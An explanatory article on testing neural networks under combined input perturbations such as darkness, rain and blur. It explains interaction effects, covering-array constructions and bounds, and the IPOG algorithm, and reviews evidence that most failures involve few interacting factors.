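# Testing neural networks on combinations of perturbations: coverage, interaction effects and cost

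## What a combined perturbation test is

A combined perturbation test measures how well a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, performs when several perturbations affect its input at the same time. A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. For example, a photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian if it is taken after dark, in rain, or with a shaking camera. Developers run perturbation tests to see how a system performs in conditions worse than those in its training data, ideally before it is installed in a car or a rescue drone.

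Most of these tests apply one disturbance at a time. For example, a network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera might find nearly all of them when the images are only darkened, only rainy or only blurred by motion. When the car drives fast on a wet night, all three conditions occur together, and the network may miss people it found under each condition alone. Darkness lowers the contrast between a person's coat and the background, rain adds bright streaks across the outline, and blur smears what remains of the edge, so the combined loss of detail may be too great for the network to detect the person.

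Wan and Wang (2026) measured failures of this kind in *M3-Test*. They put 1,500 questions about pictures to four vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. They degraded the picture in 20 ways and the wording of the question in 20 ways, then tested all 400 pairings on each question. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both in the clean version and in all 40 single tests. Of those questions, 29% and 26% failed at least one combined test. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the correct answer, "black", when the picture was slightly blurred or when some letters in the question were swapped for lookalikes, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made. Part of the effect arises because each question faced ten times as many combined tests as single ones, and so had more chances to fail. Random noise explains little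 of it, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang re-ran them, while fewer than 1% of matched passes turned into failures.

### Families, levels, configurations and scores

A *perturbation family* is one type of change to an input, such as rain. A *severity level* is one of a few strengths at which a tester applies a family, and level 0 means the family is absent. A *configuration* is a choice of one severity level for each family, which together define one combined perturbation.

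Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector chooses five families (darkness, rain, motion blur, fog and sensor noise), each with four levels: none, low, medium and high. The configuration (high, medium, low, none, none) is a very dark, rainy, slightly blurred scene without fog or sensor noise. Four levels for each of five families give 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations.

Software usually produces a combined perturbation by applying the changes one after another. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility (2026)*, a survey of machine vision for ships, describes a model of bad weather that darkens the image, then adds rain or snow, then adds haze. The order can matter because blur smooths away noise that is already there, while noise added after the blur stays sharp. If the team treated every order as a separate test, its 1,024 configurations would become 40,696 tests.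 Fixing one order in advance keeps the number at 1,024.

The result of a test is a *robustness score*. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, define it as the share of test inputs on which the network remains correct under a configuration σ:

r(σ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here N is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its correct answer, σ(xᵢ) is the input after the perturbation, and f is the network. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the score is the fraction of inputs it gets right. If the detector is right on 8,700 of 10,000 dark and rainy images, its score for that configuration is 0.87.

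The score is an average, so it can look good even when many inputs are fragile. Among questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in every single-perturbation test, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. But more than a quarter of these questions failed at least one combined test, because different questions failed under different combinations.

The formula also assumes that a correct answer still exists. A *valid input* is a perturbed input that could occur in use and for which the correct answer is still known. Perturbations that each leave an input valid can make it invalid when combined. *LIBERO-Pro2.0 (2026)*, a benchmark for robot-control networks, may contain an example. Five networks succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under each of four single changes to the task, but in only 9% to 13% under three combinations of those changes. It is suspicious that five different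 networks had nearly identical results, especially since the most common figure is 12.5%, exactly one in eight, and the benchmark uses eight evaluation tasks. This could mean that a combination made seven of the tasks impossible for any network, but a weakness shared by the five networks would explain the results equally well.

### Interaction effects

An *interaction effect* is the difference between a network's score under combined perturbations and the score that a stated rule predicts from its scores under each one alone. The choice of rule can change the sign of the effect, so a claim that two perturbations "interact" means little unless the rule is known. Suppose the detector scores 1.0 on clean images, 0.9 in darkness, 0.8 in rain, 0.7 under motion blur, and 0.45 under all three. If the perturbations acted independently, the combined score would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the actual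 score is about 5 points lower than predicted. If the separate losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 added up instead, the combined score would be 0.4, so the actual score is 5 points higher than predicted.

Combined perturbations do not always do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning? (2026)*, a study of models that read and reason about text in images, includes a small pilot that applied three perturbations at once. The combined loss was mostly close to the sum of the separate losses or below it, possibly because the perturbations destroyed some of the same information. The pilot covered one model and one severity level.

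Opposite effects can also cancel in a single score. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran robot-control networks from 400 fixed starting situations under six perturbations, first one at a time and then all together. In 54 situations, the network OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity succeeded under each perturbation alone but failed under all six together. In another 55, it failed under at least one perturbation alone but succeeded under all six. The combined success rate was therefore only 0.25 percentage points higher than the share of situations in which the network passed all six individual tests, although the two outcomes differed in 109 of the 400 situations.

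### Order is not strength

Two numbers in this field both count families and are easy to confuse. One is the *order* of a configuration, which is the number of families present at a level above 0 in a single test. The 1,024 configurations of the pedestrian example divide by order as follows.

| Order | Configurations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | clean image |
| 1 | 15 | medium rain only |
| 2 | 90 | high darkness, medium rain |
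| 3 | 270 | high darkness, medium rain, low blur |
| 4 | 405 | everything except sensor noise |
| 5 | 243 | all five families present |

A *t-way combination* specifies a level for each of t families and leaves the levels of the others open. "High darkness with medium rain" and "high darkness with no fog" are both two-way combinations. The five families form ten pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 choices of levels each, which gives 160 two-way combinations. They also form ten triples with 64 choices each, which gives 640 three-way combinations. A list of tests has *strength* t if every t-way combination appears in at least one of its configurations.

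A list of high-order tests can still have low strength. If the team ran all 243 configurations of order five, the list would lack even strength 1, because "no fog" would never occur. A list can also reach strength 2 without any tests of order two. The clean image and the 15 single-perturbation tests contain 70 of the 160 two-way combinations and miss the 90 in which both families are present. Another list of 16 tests, made up of the clean image and 15 tests of order four, can contain all 160. A list that reaches a chosen strength is called a covering array.

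### One corruption at a time

The convention of testing perturbations separately owes much to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used programs to apply 15 corruptions, including motion blur, snow, fog and several kinds of noise, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 tests. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. The average of the 15 ratios is the network's "mean corruption error".

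Each of the 75 tests has order one, meaning it applies a single perturbation, if we ignore the light JPEG compression of the stored files. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that people cope well with snow, blur, pixelation and new combinations of them, but their benchmark does not test networks on such combinations. The design does let every laboratory run the same 75 tests and attribute a drop in score under fog alone to the fog.

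Testing every combination of corruptions would have made the benchmark impractical to run. Each of the 15 corruptions can be absent or applied at one of five severity levels, which gives 6¹⁵ configurations, or about 470 billion. A computer that finished one configuration every second would need almost 15,000 years to test them all.

Some recent benchmarks still apply corruptions one at a time. *AegisBench (2026)*, which tests the detection of people in aerial search-and-rescue images, does this while acknowledging that "a real night flood combines several". *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving (2026)* also tests glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion separately. *SpaceDG (2026)*, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, includes six hand-written mixtures, each combining one main degradation with milder ones. These mixtures resemble real scenes, but they leave nearly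 all of the possible combinations untested, and the six scores don't show whether a model would do worse on the rest.

### What one test costs

The number of configurations matters more because each one has to be tested on many images. A robustness score is an estimate from a sample, and a small sample makes it imprecise. For a network whose true score is 0.8, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / N), where N is the number of images. This is 4 percentage points with 100 images, about as large as the interaction effects in the worked example above, and 0.4 points with 10,000 images.

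Testers therefore run each configuration on a large set of inputs. *TestifAI* (Arif and colleagues) used five test sets of between 1,000 and 12,630 inputs. With 10,000 images, three families at six levels require 2.16 million runs of the network. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) later ran all 1,296 configurations of four families at six levels on 10,000 images, or about 13 million runs. The 1,024 configurations of the pedestrian example would need about 10 million runs on a test set of that size, and adding a sixth family at four levels would raise this to 41 million.

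Robots are slower to test than image classifiers because each trial is a whole attempt at a task, which took up to 520 control steps in Sawada and Kasahara's experiments. They ran 8,400 perturbed trials for each network and could run only one combined condition per severity level, with all six perturbations present. Even with 400 trials in each condition, the quarter-point difference for OpenVLA-OFT has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

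### Which combinations to test

Testers cannot run every combination, and researchers have proposed five ways to choose among them. One is to run a covering array, so that every pair or triple of levels occurs in at least one test. Another is to count which combinations an existing dataset already contains and to collect or generate the missing ones. Some researchers instead measure coverage over combinations of the network's internal activations, or of features that another model has learned from the data. A fourth method, which takes less computation, is to run only single and paired tests and predict the scores of all higher-order configurations from them. Finally, a search program can look for the configurations that reduce the network's performance most while leaving the input recognisable.

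The five approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether single-perturbation results predict combined results well enough to replace the combined tests. The second is which combined inputs are valid tests, since a heavily degraded image may no longer have a correct answer. The third is whether a fixed testing budget should be used to guarantee that certain combinations were tried, to estimate the average score, or to find a few severe failures.

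## How covering arrays fit every pair or triple into few tests

A covering array needs few tests because each configuration tests many combinations at once. A dark, rainy, blurred picture covers the pairs darkness-rain, darkness-blur and rain-blur. With five families, every configuration contains ten pairs, so a well-chosen list can cover the 160 two-way combinations of the pedestrian example with a small fraction of its 1,024 configurations.

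A covering array, written CA(N; t, k, v), is a table with N rows and k columns. Each row is a test, each column is a perturbation family, and each entry is one of v severity levels. The array has strength t if every combination of severity levels for any t families appears in at least one row. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, write the smallest possible N as CAN(t, k, v), the covering array number.

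In *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, Kampel (2024) traces the idea behind covering arrays to engineers who tested logic circuits in the 1980s and to Mandl's 1985 proposal for testing compilers. Sloane introduced the term "covering array" in 1993.

### A nine-row example

Take only darkness, rain and motion blur, each at three levels: 0 (none), 1 and 2. There are 27 configurations. A tester can cover every pair with nine of them by running all nine combinations of darkness and rain and setting the blur by a formula:

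blur = (darkness + rain) mod 3

Here "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, so 2 + 2 = 4 gives a blur level of 1.

| Test | Darkness | Rain | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The darkness and rain columns contain all nine pairs by construction. In the three tests with darkness at level 1, rain runs through 0, 1 and 2 while blur runs through 1, 2 and 0, so each blur level occurs once. The same happens at the other darkness levels, because adding a fixed number only changes where the cycle starts. Darkness and rain play the same role in the formula, so the argument also works for rain and blur. Every pair of levels from two different columns therefore appears exactly once.

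Each test contains only one triple, so the same nine tests cover just 9 of the 27. The most severe combination, with all three families at level 2, is missing because the only test with darkness 2 and rain 2 has blur 1. A detector that failed only under that combination would pass all nine tests.

A tester who wants that configuration can add it as a tenth test, or keep to nine tests by setting blur to 2 × (darkness + rain) mod 3. The table then still contains every pair, and it now includes (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2). *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) prints a nine-row array whose first three columns are this version, and which can include a fourth family without more tests. Some sets of rows do require more tests. Nine tests can cover every pair only if no pair repeats, so a list that includes both (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), which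 share a darkness-rain pair, needs at least ten.

### Sixteen, 64 and 256 tests

For the full pedestrian example, with five families at four levels each, 16 tests are enough to cover every pair, 64 to cover every triple and 256 to cover every four-way combination.

Darkness and rain alone have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and each test contains only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. By the same argument, if each family has v values, covering every combination of values from any t families takes at least vᵗ tests. With four values, that is 4² = 16 for pairs, 4³ = 64 for triples and 4⁴ = 256 for sets of four.

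The 256-test list is the easiest to build because the method used for the nine-row table still works. The tester runs all 256 combinations of darkness, rain, blur and fog, and sets sensor noise to the sum of their levels mod 4. The levels of any four families then determine the level of the fifth, so every four-way combination occurs exactly once.

Covering only pairs in 16 tests is harder, because the tester can freely choose the levels of just two families and must calculate the other three from them. Ordinary arithmetic mod 4 doesn't work for this. Since 2 × 0 and 2 × 2 both leave a remainder of 0, a formula that doubles a level gives the same result for "none" and "medium". A *finite field* avoids this problem. It is a set of symbols with its own addition and multiplication tables, in which division by anything except 0 always works. Finite fields exist when the number of elements is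 a prime or a power of a prime, such as 4. Grömping describes a construction that Bose published in 1938, which uses a field with q elements to cover all pairs of up to q + 1 families in q² tests. With q = 4, it covers all pairs of the example's five families in 16 tests.

The grid below contains one such array. Each cell is a test, and its three digits are the levels of blur, fog and noise, from 0 (none) to 3 (high).

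| | Rain 0 | Rain 1 | Rain 2 | Rain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Darkness 0** | 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 | 3 1 2 |
| **Darkness 1** | 1 1 1 | 0 3 2 | 3 2 0 | 2 0 3 |
| **Darkness 2** | 2 2 2 | 3 0 1 | 0 1 3 | 1 3 0 |
| **Darkness 3** | 3 3 3 | 2 1 0 | 1 0 2 | 0 2 1 |

Each row and each column of the grid contains all four values of the first digit, so every blur level is tested with every level of darkness and every level of rain. The same is true of the second and third digits. The grid also covers every pair of levels among blur, fog and noise. For example, no two of the 16 cells have the same first two digits, so all 16 combinations of those digits appear.

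Bush extended the method to higher strengths in 1952. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) explains how it works. Each test corresponds to a polynomial with t coefficients from the field. The polynomial's values at the four elements of the field set the levels of four families, and the coefficient of its highest power sets the level of the fifth. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola and four a cubic, and the same holds in a finite field, even if the highest coefficient replaces one of the points. The levels of any t families therefore determine the polynomial, and so the test. There are 4ᵗ such polynomials, which gives 16 tests for pairs, 64 for triples and 256 for four-way combinations.

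The 16-test array covers exactly a quarter of the example's 640 three-way combinations. Each test contains ten of them, one for each set of three families, which makes 160 in total. None repeats, because two tests that shared three levels would also share a pair, and each pair occurs only once. By the same reasoning, the array covers a sixteenth of the four-way combinations.

High darkness and high rain occur together only in the bottom right cell of the grid, where there is no blur, so these 16 tests would miss a detector failure that requires all three to be high. No test applies all five families at once, either. Swapping the labels "none" and "high" in every column would turn the clean image into the configuration with everything at high, but the array would then lack the clean image. In any 16-test array for this example, every two tests have the same level for exactly one family. The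 clean image and the all-high configuration have no levels in common, so including both requires a seventeenth test.

### Orthogonal arrays and unequal levels

The lists above are all *orthogonal arrays*, in which every t-way combination appears the same number of times (once, in these lists). A covering array only has to contain each combination at least once. Every orthogonal array is therefore a covering array, but most covering arrays are not orthogonal.

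Equal counts let a statistician compare average scores at different rain levels without one level being paired with darkness more often than another. According to Kampel, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories designed software tests in the early 1990s with orthogonal arrays, which have these equal counts, but such arrays do not exist for every number of families and levels. A covering array always exists, because the complete list of configurations is itself a covering array.

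The looser condition saves tests if the team adds a sixth family, such as dirt on the lens, also at four levels. An orthogonal array of strength 2 then needs at least 32 tests, because the number must be a multiple of 16 and 16 tests are too few for six families. The smallest covering array has 19 tests, according to a list of known minimum sizes in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). Those 19 tests contain 285 pairs in total but only 240 different ones, so some pairs occur more than once. A seventh family raises the minimum for a covering array to 21.

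Real perturbation families rarely have the same number of levels. A table whose columns have different level counts is a *mixed-level* covering array. Colbourn's survey *Combinatorial aspects of covering arrays* (2004) gives the product of the t largest level counts as a lower bound on the number of tests. Suppose darkness and rain keep four levels, blur and fog have three each, and sensor noise is only on or off. Covering the pairs takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 tests, and covering the triples takes at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

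The tester can reach 16 by reusing the grid. If a column contains a level that its family no longer has, the tester can replace it with any permitted level without losing any of the remaining pairs. The same substitution in the 64-test array covers all the triples, so the minimum for triples is between 48 and 64.

### Why the number of tests grows so slowly

Each new four-level family multiplies the number of configurations by four, but the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows far more slowly. Sarkar and Colbourn explain why with a short argument about random lists, which is the starting point for their own, tighter bounds.

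Suppose a tester fills in N rows completely at random. A particular t-way combination appears in a given row with probability 1/vᵗ, so it is missing from that row with probability 1 − v⁻ᵗ and from all N rows with probability (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t families out of k, each with vᵗ combinations of levels. The expected number of combinations missing from the list is therefore

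C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

If the average number of missing combinations is below 1, at least one list of N rows must have none missing, because the number missing from any list is a whole number. That list is a covering array with N rows.

Ten perturbation families at four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 two-way combinations. The expected number missing from N uniformly random tests is 720 × (15/16)ᴺ, which first falls below 1 at N = 102. Twenty families have 3,040 two-way combinations, and the same calculation gives 125 tests, even though the number of possible configurations rises from about a million to about 1.1 trillion.

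The number of tests grows slowly because each extra random test covers, on average, a sixteenth of the combinations still missing. Doubling the number of families roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and about 22 more tests offset this by cutting the number of missing combinations to a quarter. Going from 20 families to 40 therefore adds 22 tests, for a total of 147. Since each doubling adds about the same number of tests, the number required for fixed t and v is at most proportional to log k.

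The number of tests, N, must grow at least logarithmically with the number of families, k. Sarkar and Colbourn point out that no two columns of a covering array can be identical, because the two families would then never appear at different levels. N tests allow only vᴺ different columns, so k is at most vᴺ, and N must be at least the base-v logarithm of k.

*Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) cites a proof by Gargano, Körner and Vaccaro that, for pairs, the minimum number of tests approaches (v/2) · log₂ k as k grows, where v is the number of levels and k is the number of families. With four levels, each doubling of the number of families adds about two tests, compared with 22 under the random argument.

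Raising the strength t increases the number of tests much more. The tests without darkness must contain every (t−1)-way combination of the other families, and so must the tests at each of low, medium and high darkness. A list of strength t therefore needs at least four times as many tests as a list of strength t − 1 for one family fewer. Repeating this argument gives a lower bound of roughly (vᵗ⁻¹/2) · log₂(k − t + 1), which *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026) applies to a problem about computer networks. Because t is in the exponent, raising it by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

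The table shows the effect for ten families at four levels. The last column comes from the tables in Colbourn and colleagues.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Floor (4ᵗ) | Enough by the random argument | Smallest array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 102 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 569 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 2,783 | 508 |

The random argument gives the right kind of growth but overstates the number of tests by a factor of four or five. Most of the excess comes from the end of the list, where a random test rarely contains any of the few combinations still missing. We can shorten the list by stopping the random tests early and adding one test for each missing combination. With ten families, 59 random tests miss just under 16 pairs on average, so some list of 59 misses at most 15, and 74 tests are enough instead of 102.

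In larger problems, the same remedy can produce smaller arrays than more sophisticated methods. Sarkar and Colbourn applied it to 54 families at three levels with strength 6, which requires covering 18.8 billion combinations. Stopping after 12,402 random tests and then adding tests for the uncovered combinations gives an array of 13,162 tests. The plain random argument guarantees an array of 17,236 tests, and the best array known at the time had 17,197.

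Adding a family to a good array sometimes requires no extra tests. Colbourn and colleagues found a 24-test array that covers all pairs of 12 families at four levels each, so a team using it for ten families can add two more and still run 24 tests. Their array for 13 families has 25 tests. They found these arrays by *simulated annealing*, a search that makes small random changes to a table and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

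### Building an array with IPOG

Few testers construct arrays from finite fields, because their families seldom have a convenient number of levels. Most use a program that builds the list greedily, taking the best available step each time and never going back. Some programs add one complete test at a time, chosen to contain as many missing combinations as possible. IPOG, short for "in-parameter-order-general", instead adds one family at a time. It first adds a column to an existing array, then adds rows if any combinations are still missing, which Kampel describes as growth in two dimensions.

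The three-level example is small enough to follow by hand. For strength 2, the algorithm starts with all nine combinations of the first two families, darkness and rain. The *horizontal growth* step then adds the blur column. Going down the list, the algorithm gives each test the blur level that covers the most new pairs. In the version below, ties go to the lower level.

| Test | Darkness | Rain | Blur chosen | New pairs |
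|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After nine tests, the list contains 16 of the 18 pairs that involve blur. The two missing pairs are darkness 1 with blur 2 and rain 1 with blur 2. In the *vertical growth* step, the algorithm adds tests for the missing pairs, combining several in one test where it can. One test, (1, 1, 2), covers both.

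The result has ten tests, one more than necessary. The extra test results from the choice made in test 5, where blur levels 0 and 2 would each have added two new pairs. Level 2 leads to the nine-row table at the start of this section, but the algorithm could not determine that when it chose level 0.

To add fog as a fourth family, the algorithm would keep these ten tests, add a fog column in the same way, and then add rows for any missing pairs that involve fog. When a new row needs levels for only two families, the algorithm can leave the other entries open and use them later to cover pairs that are still missing. For strength 3, it starts from all combinations of the first three families and counts new triples instead of new pairs. A tester can also begin with a list of required configurations and let the algorithm complete it.

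The best-known implementation is ACTS (Automated Combinatorial Testing for Software), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PICT, a free command-line program from Microsoft, also uses a greedy algorithm but builds one test at a time. Both accept families with different numbers of levels and can leave out combinations that cannot occur. According to Kampel, most tools use greedy algorithms because they are fast and flexible in this way, even though most of the smallest known arrays now come from other methods.

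Testers can also download finished arrays from NIST's *Covering Array Tables*, which contain 21,964 arrays made with IPOG-F, a refined version of the algorithm. Grömping warned in a 2025 talk, *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, that some of these are substantially larger than the best known arrays. For years, Charles Colbourn's tables were the standard reference for the best known sizes. They covered strengths 2 to 6, up to 25 levels and at least 10,000 families, and listed sizes with a short note on each construction, but not the arrays themselves. The tables went offline in 2025 after Colbourn retired and the university redesigned its website. Grömping keeps a copy from November 2024 and is turning many of the constructions into software that produces the arrays.

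### How hard it is to find the smallest array

When each family is either on or off, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair. For k families, it is the smallest N for which k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Four families need five tests, and ten need only six. NIST uses the five-test array for four families as its example of an optimal array.

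The construction turns every family off in the first test and on in exactly ⌈N/2⌉ of the other N − 1, with a different pattern for each family. Any two families then appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are off in the first test. Both are on in at least one other test, because two sets of ⌈N/2⌉ tests cannot fit into N − 1 tests without overlapping. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their patterns differ but both are on in the same number of tests.

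No comparable formula is known for three or more levels, or for strengths above 2. Researchers know the exact minimum in many individual cases, such as those where a finite-field construction meets the lower bound, and they have found some others by exhaustive computer search.

Many papers state that finding a smallest covering array is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Kampel reviewed these claims and found no proof behind them. Several rely on a 1988 result by Seroussi and Bshouty, which shows that a different problem is NP-hard. In that problem, the tester specifies which groups of inputs need full coverage. A covering array must cover every group of t families, which is a special case of that problem, and a special case of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

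When every family is on/off, a computer can quickly construct a smallest array that covers all pairs, using the patterns described above. If the tester needs to cover only certain pairs, the problem becomes NP-hard, even though there are fewer combinations to cover. Forbidding some combinations can also make the problem harder. With three or more levels, just deciding whether any single test avoids every pair on a given list is NP-complete. For ordinary covering arrays with more than two levels or a strength above 2, Kampel lists the difficulty of finding a smallest array as unknown, and admits to having once published the mistaken claim too.

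The *density algorithm* quickly finds reasonably small arrays. It picks each new test to cover at least as many missing combinations as a random test would on average. For fixed t and v, its running time grows polynomially with the number of families, and the size of its arrays grows logarithmically.

A good covering array is often only slightly larger than the smallest possible one. For ten families at four levels each, covering every pair takes at least 21 tests, because seven families already need that many. An array with 24 tests is available, so the smallest possible array would save the team at most three tests.

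## The case for covering low-order combinations

Sixteen tests can contain every pair of levels in the pedestrian example, but they are worth running only if they are likely to expose the detector's failures. The usual argument for expecting this comes from software testing. Its main proponents, Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker at NIST and Yu Lei at the University of Texas at Arlington, hold that most failures of ordinary programs depend on only a few factors acting together.

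Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and the packet volume exceeds a certain rate. The other settings make no difference, so any test with this pair of conditions exposes the fault. A test list that covers every pair of conditions must include such a test, even if nobody suspected that the two settings were connected.

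Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo argue in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that if combinations of at most n inputs trigger every fault in a program, then testing all n-way combinations is as good as testing every possible input setting. A device with 20 inputs that each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible settings, but they estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover all four-way combinations.

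The argument assumes that the program does not depend on complicated sequences of events and that each input has a small number of separate values. For a continuous input, testers divide the values into ranges and assume that the program treats all values in a range alike. Severity levels for rain or blur rely on the same assumption.

Nobody knows n in advance. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo propose estimating it from the failure history of similar systems, and NIST and others have compiled several such histories. In these histories, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule* in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*.

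### The software evidence

The main evidence covers six kinds of software. The table, based on figures in Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with at most the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
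| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The medical data come from 15 years of US recalls of software-controlled devices, which Wallace and Kuhn reviewed in 2001. Only 109 of the 342 recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002), Kuhn and Reilly examined 194 bug reports for the Mozilla browser and 171 for the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing. The network security figures come from a 2006 dissertation by Bell. For the last row, Kuhn and Okun used a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with planted errors.

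Covering every pair would have triggered 97% of the medical failures but only 53% of the planted ones. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei therefore warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for critical software. NIST recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations.

These records include only failures that somebody found and described, and Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that these may have been the easier bugs to find. With four levels per factor, a random test contains a particular two-way combination one time in 16 and a particular five-way combination one time in 1,024. If a program had as many five-way faults as two-way faults, users would run into each two-way fault 64 times as often as each five-way fault, and early bug reports would contain few five-way faults.

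Errors in counting the conditions could make the figures too high or too low. Users who reported server bugs often listed all their configuration settings, some of which may have been irrelevant. A browser bug report might name one function as the trigger even though that function set several conditions.

In Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's data, medical devices in use failed under simpler conditions than software still in development. If testers find the easy faults first, the opposite should be true, because the faults left in released products should need more factors to trigger them. The later network security figures, also from products in use, fit that expectation better, since single factors account for only 17% of those failures. NIST describes the available data as "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

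Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the pattern arises from branches in programs, such as "if the pressure is below 10". A faulty line inside a branch runs only when the branch's conditions hold. In 7,685 branching statements from five airborne systems, 74% depended on one variable, 94% on at most two and 98% on at most three. Most of the recorded failures needed somewhat more factors than one would expect from these percentages. One likely reason is that programmers nest branches, so several conditions must hold before the program reaches the faulty line.

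### Pairwise tests of three steering networks

In 2021, Chandrasekaran, Lei, Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues applied the idea to image transformations in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They hypothesised that combinations of a few transformations would also account for most of a neural network's failures, and believed they were the first to test driving networks with covering arrays of image transformations.

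They borrowed their transformations from DeepTest, a program that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built to test self-driving software. DeepTest alters road photographs, for example by adding blur, fog or rain, and checks whether a network's steering changes when it should not. It looks for images that raise *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's internal units that at least one test activates. Tian and colleagues found thousands of errors in three networks from a public competition run by Udacity.

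Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three networks from the same competition, named Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo. Each uses camera images to predict a steering angle on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0.1 corresponds to 2.5 degrees. The team divided the scale into bands of 0.1 and randomly chose one photograph from each band that contained any, which gave 19 seed images.

Seven families of transformation (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear and shift), with ten values each, produced 70 altered versions of every photograph. The team kept a transformation for a given photograph only if it changed the output of each of the three networks by at most 0.1. This is circular, because which tests count as valid depends partly on the networks being tested, but it removed every transformation that alone would have made a network fail. Between 16 and 50 transformations remained per photograph.

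For each photograph, the ACTS program then built a list of tests covering every pair of retained values from different families. The team applied the transformations in a fixed order and counted a test as inconsistent if the network's output differed by more than 0.1 from its output on the original photograph.

On one photograph, Autumn was inconsistent on 29 of the 121 tests and Chauffeur on 95. Rambo was much more consistent and had no inconsistent tests on eight of the 19 photographs. When the team raised the limit to 0.2, Rambo passed every test on 16 photographs, while Autumn and Chauffeur each still failed more than a quarter of the tests on several.

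The experiment shows that combinations can cause failures that no retained transformation causes alone, but it does not show that the transformations amplified each other's effects. The same limit of 0.1 applied to single transformations and to combinations, so two transformations that each moved the steering by 0.06 in the same direction could cause a failure by adding up to 0.12.

The number of factors behind each failure is also unknown, because most tests probably changed many families at once. The test counts support this. Nine of the 19 photographs had 121 tests, which is probably 11 × 11, although the study does not explain the number. A family that kept all ten values would have 11 levels, counting "unchanged", and two such families need at least 121 tests to cover their pairs. Other photographs had 110, 55 or 33 tests, which are also multiples of 11, and blur kept all ten of its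 values on 18 photographs.

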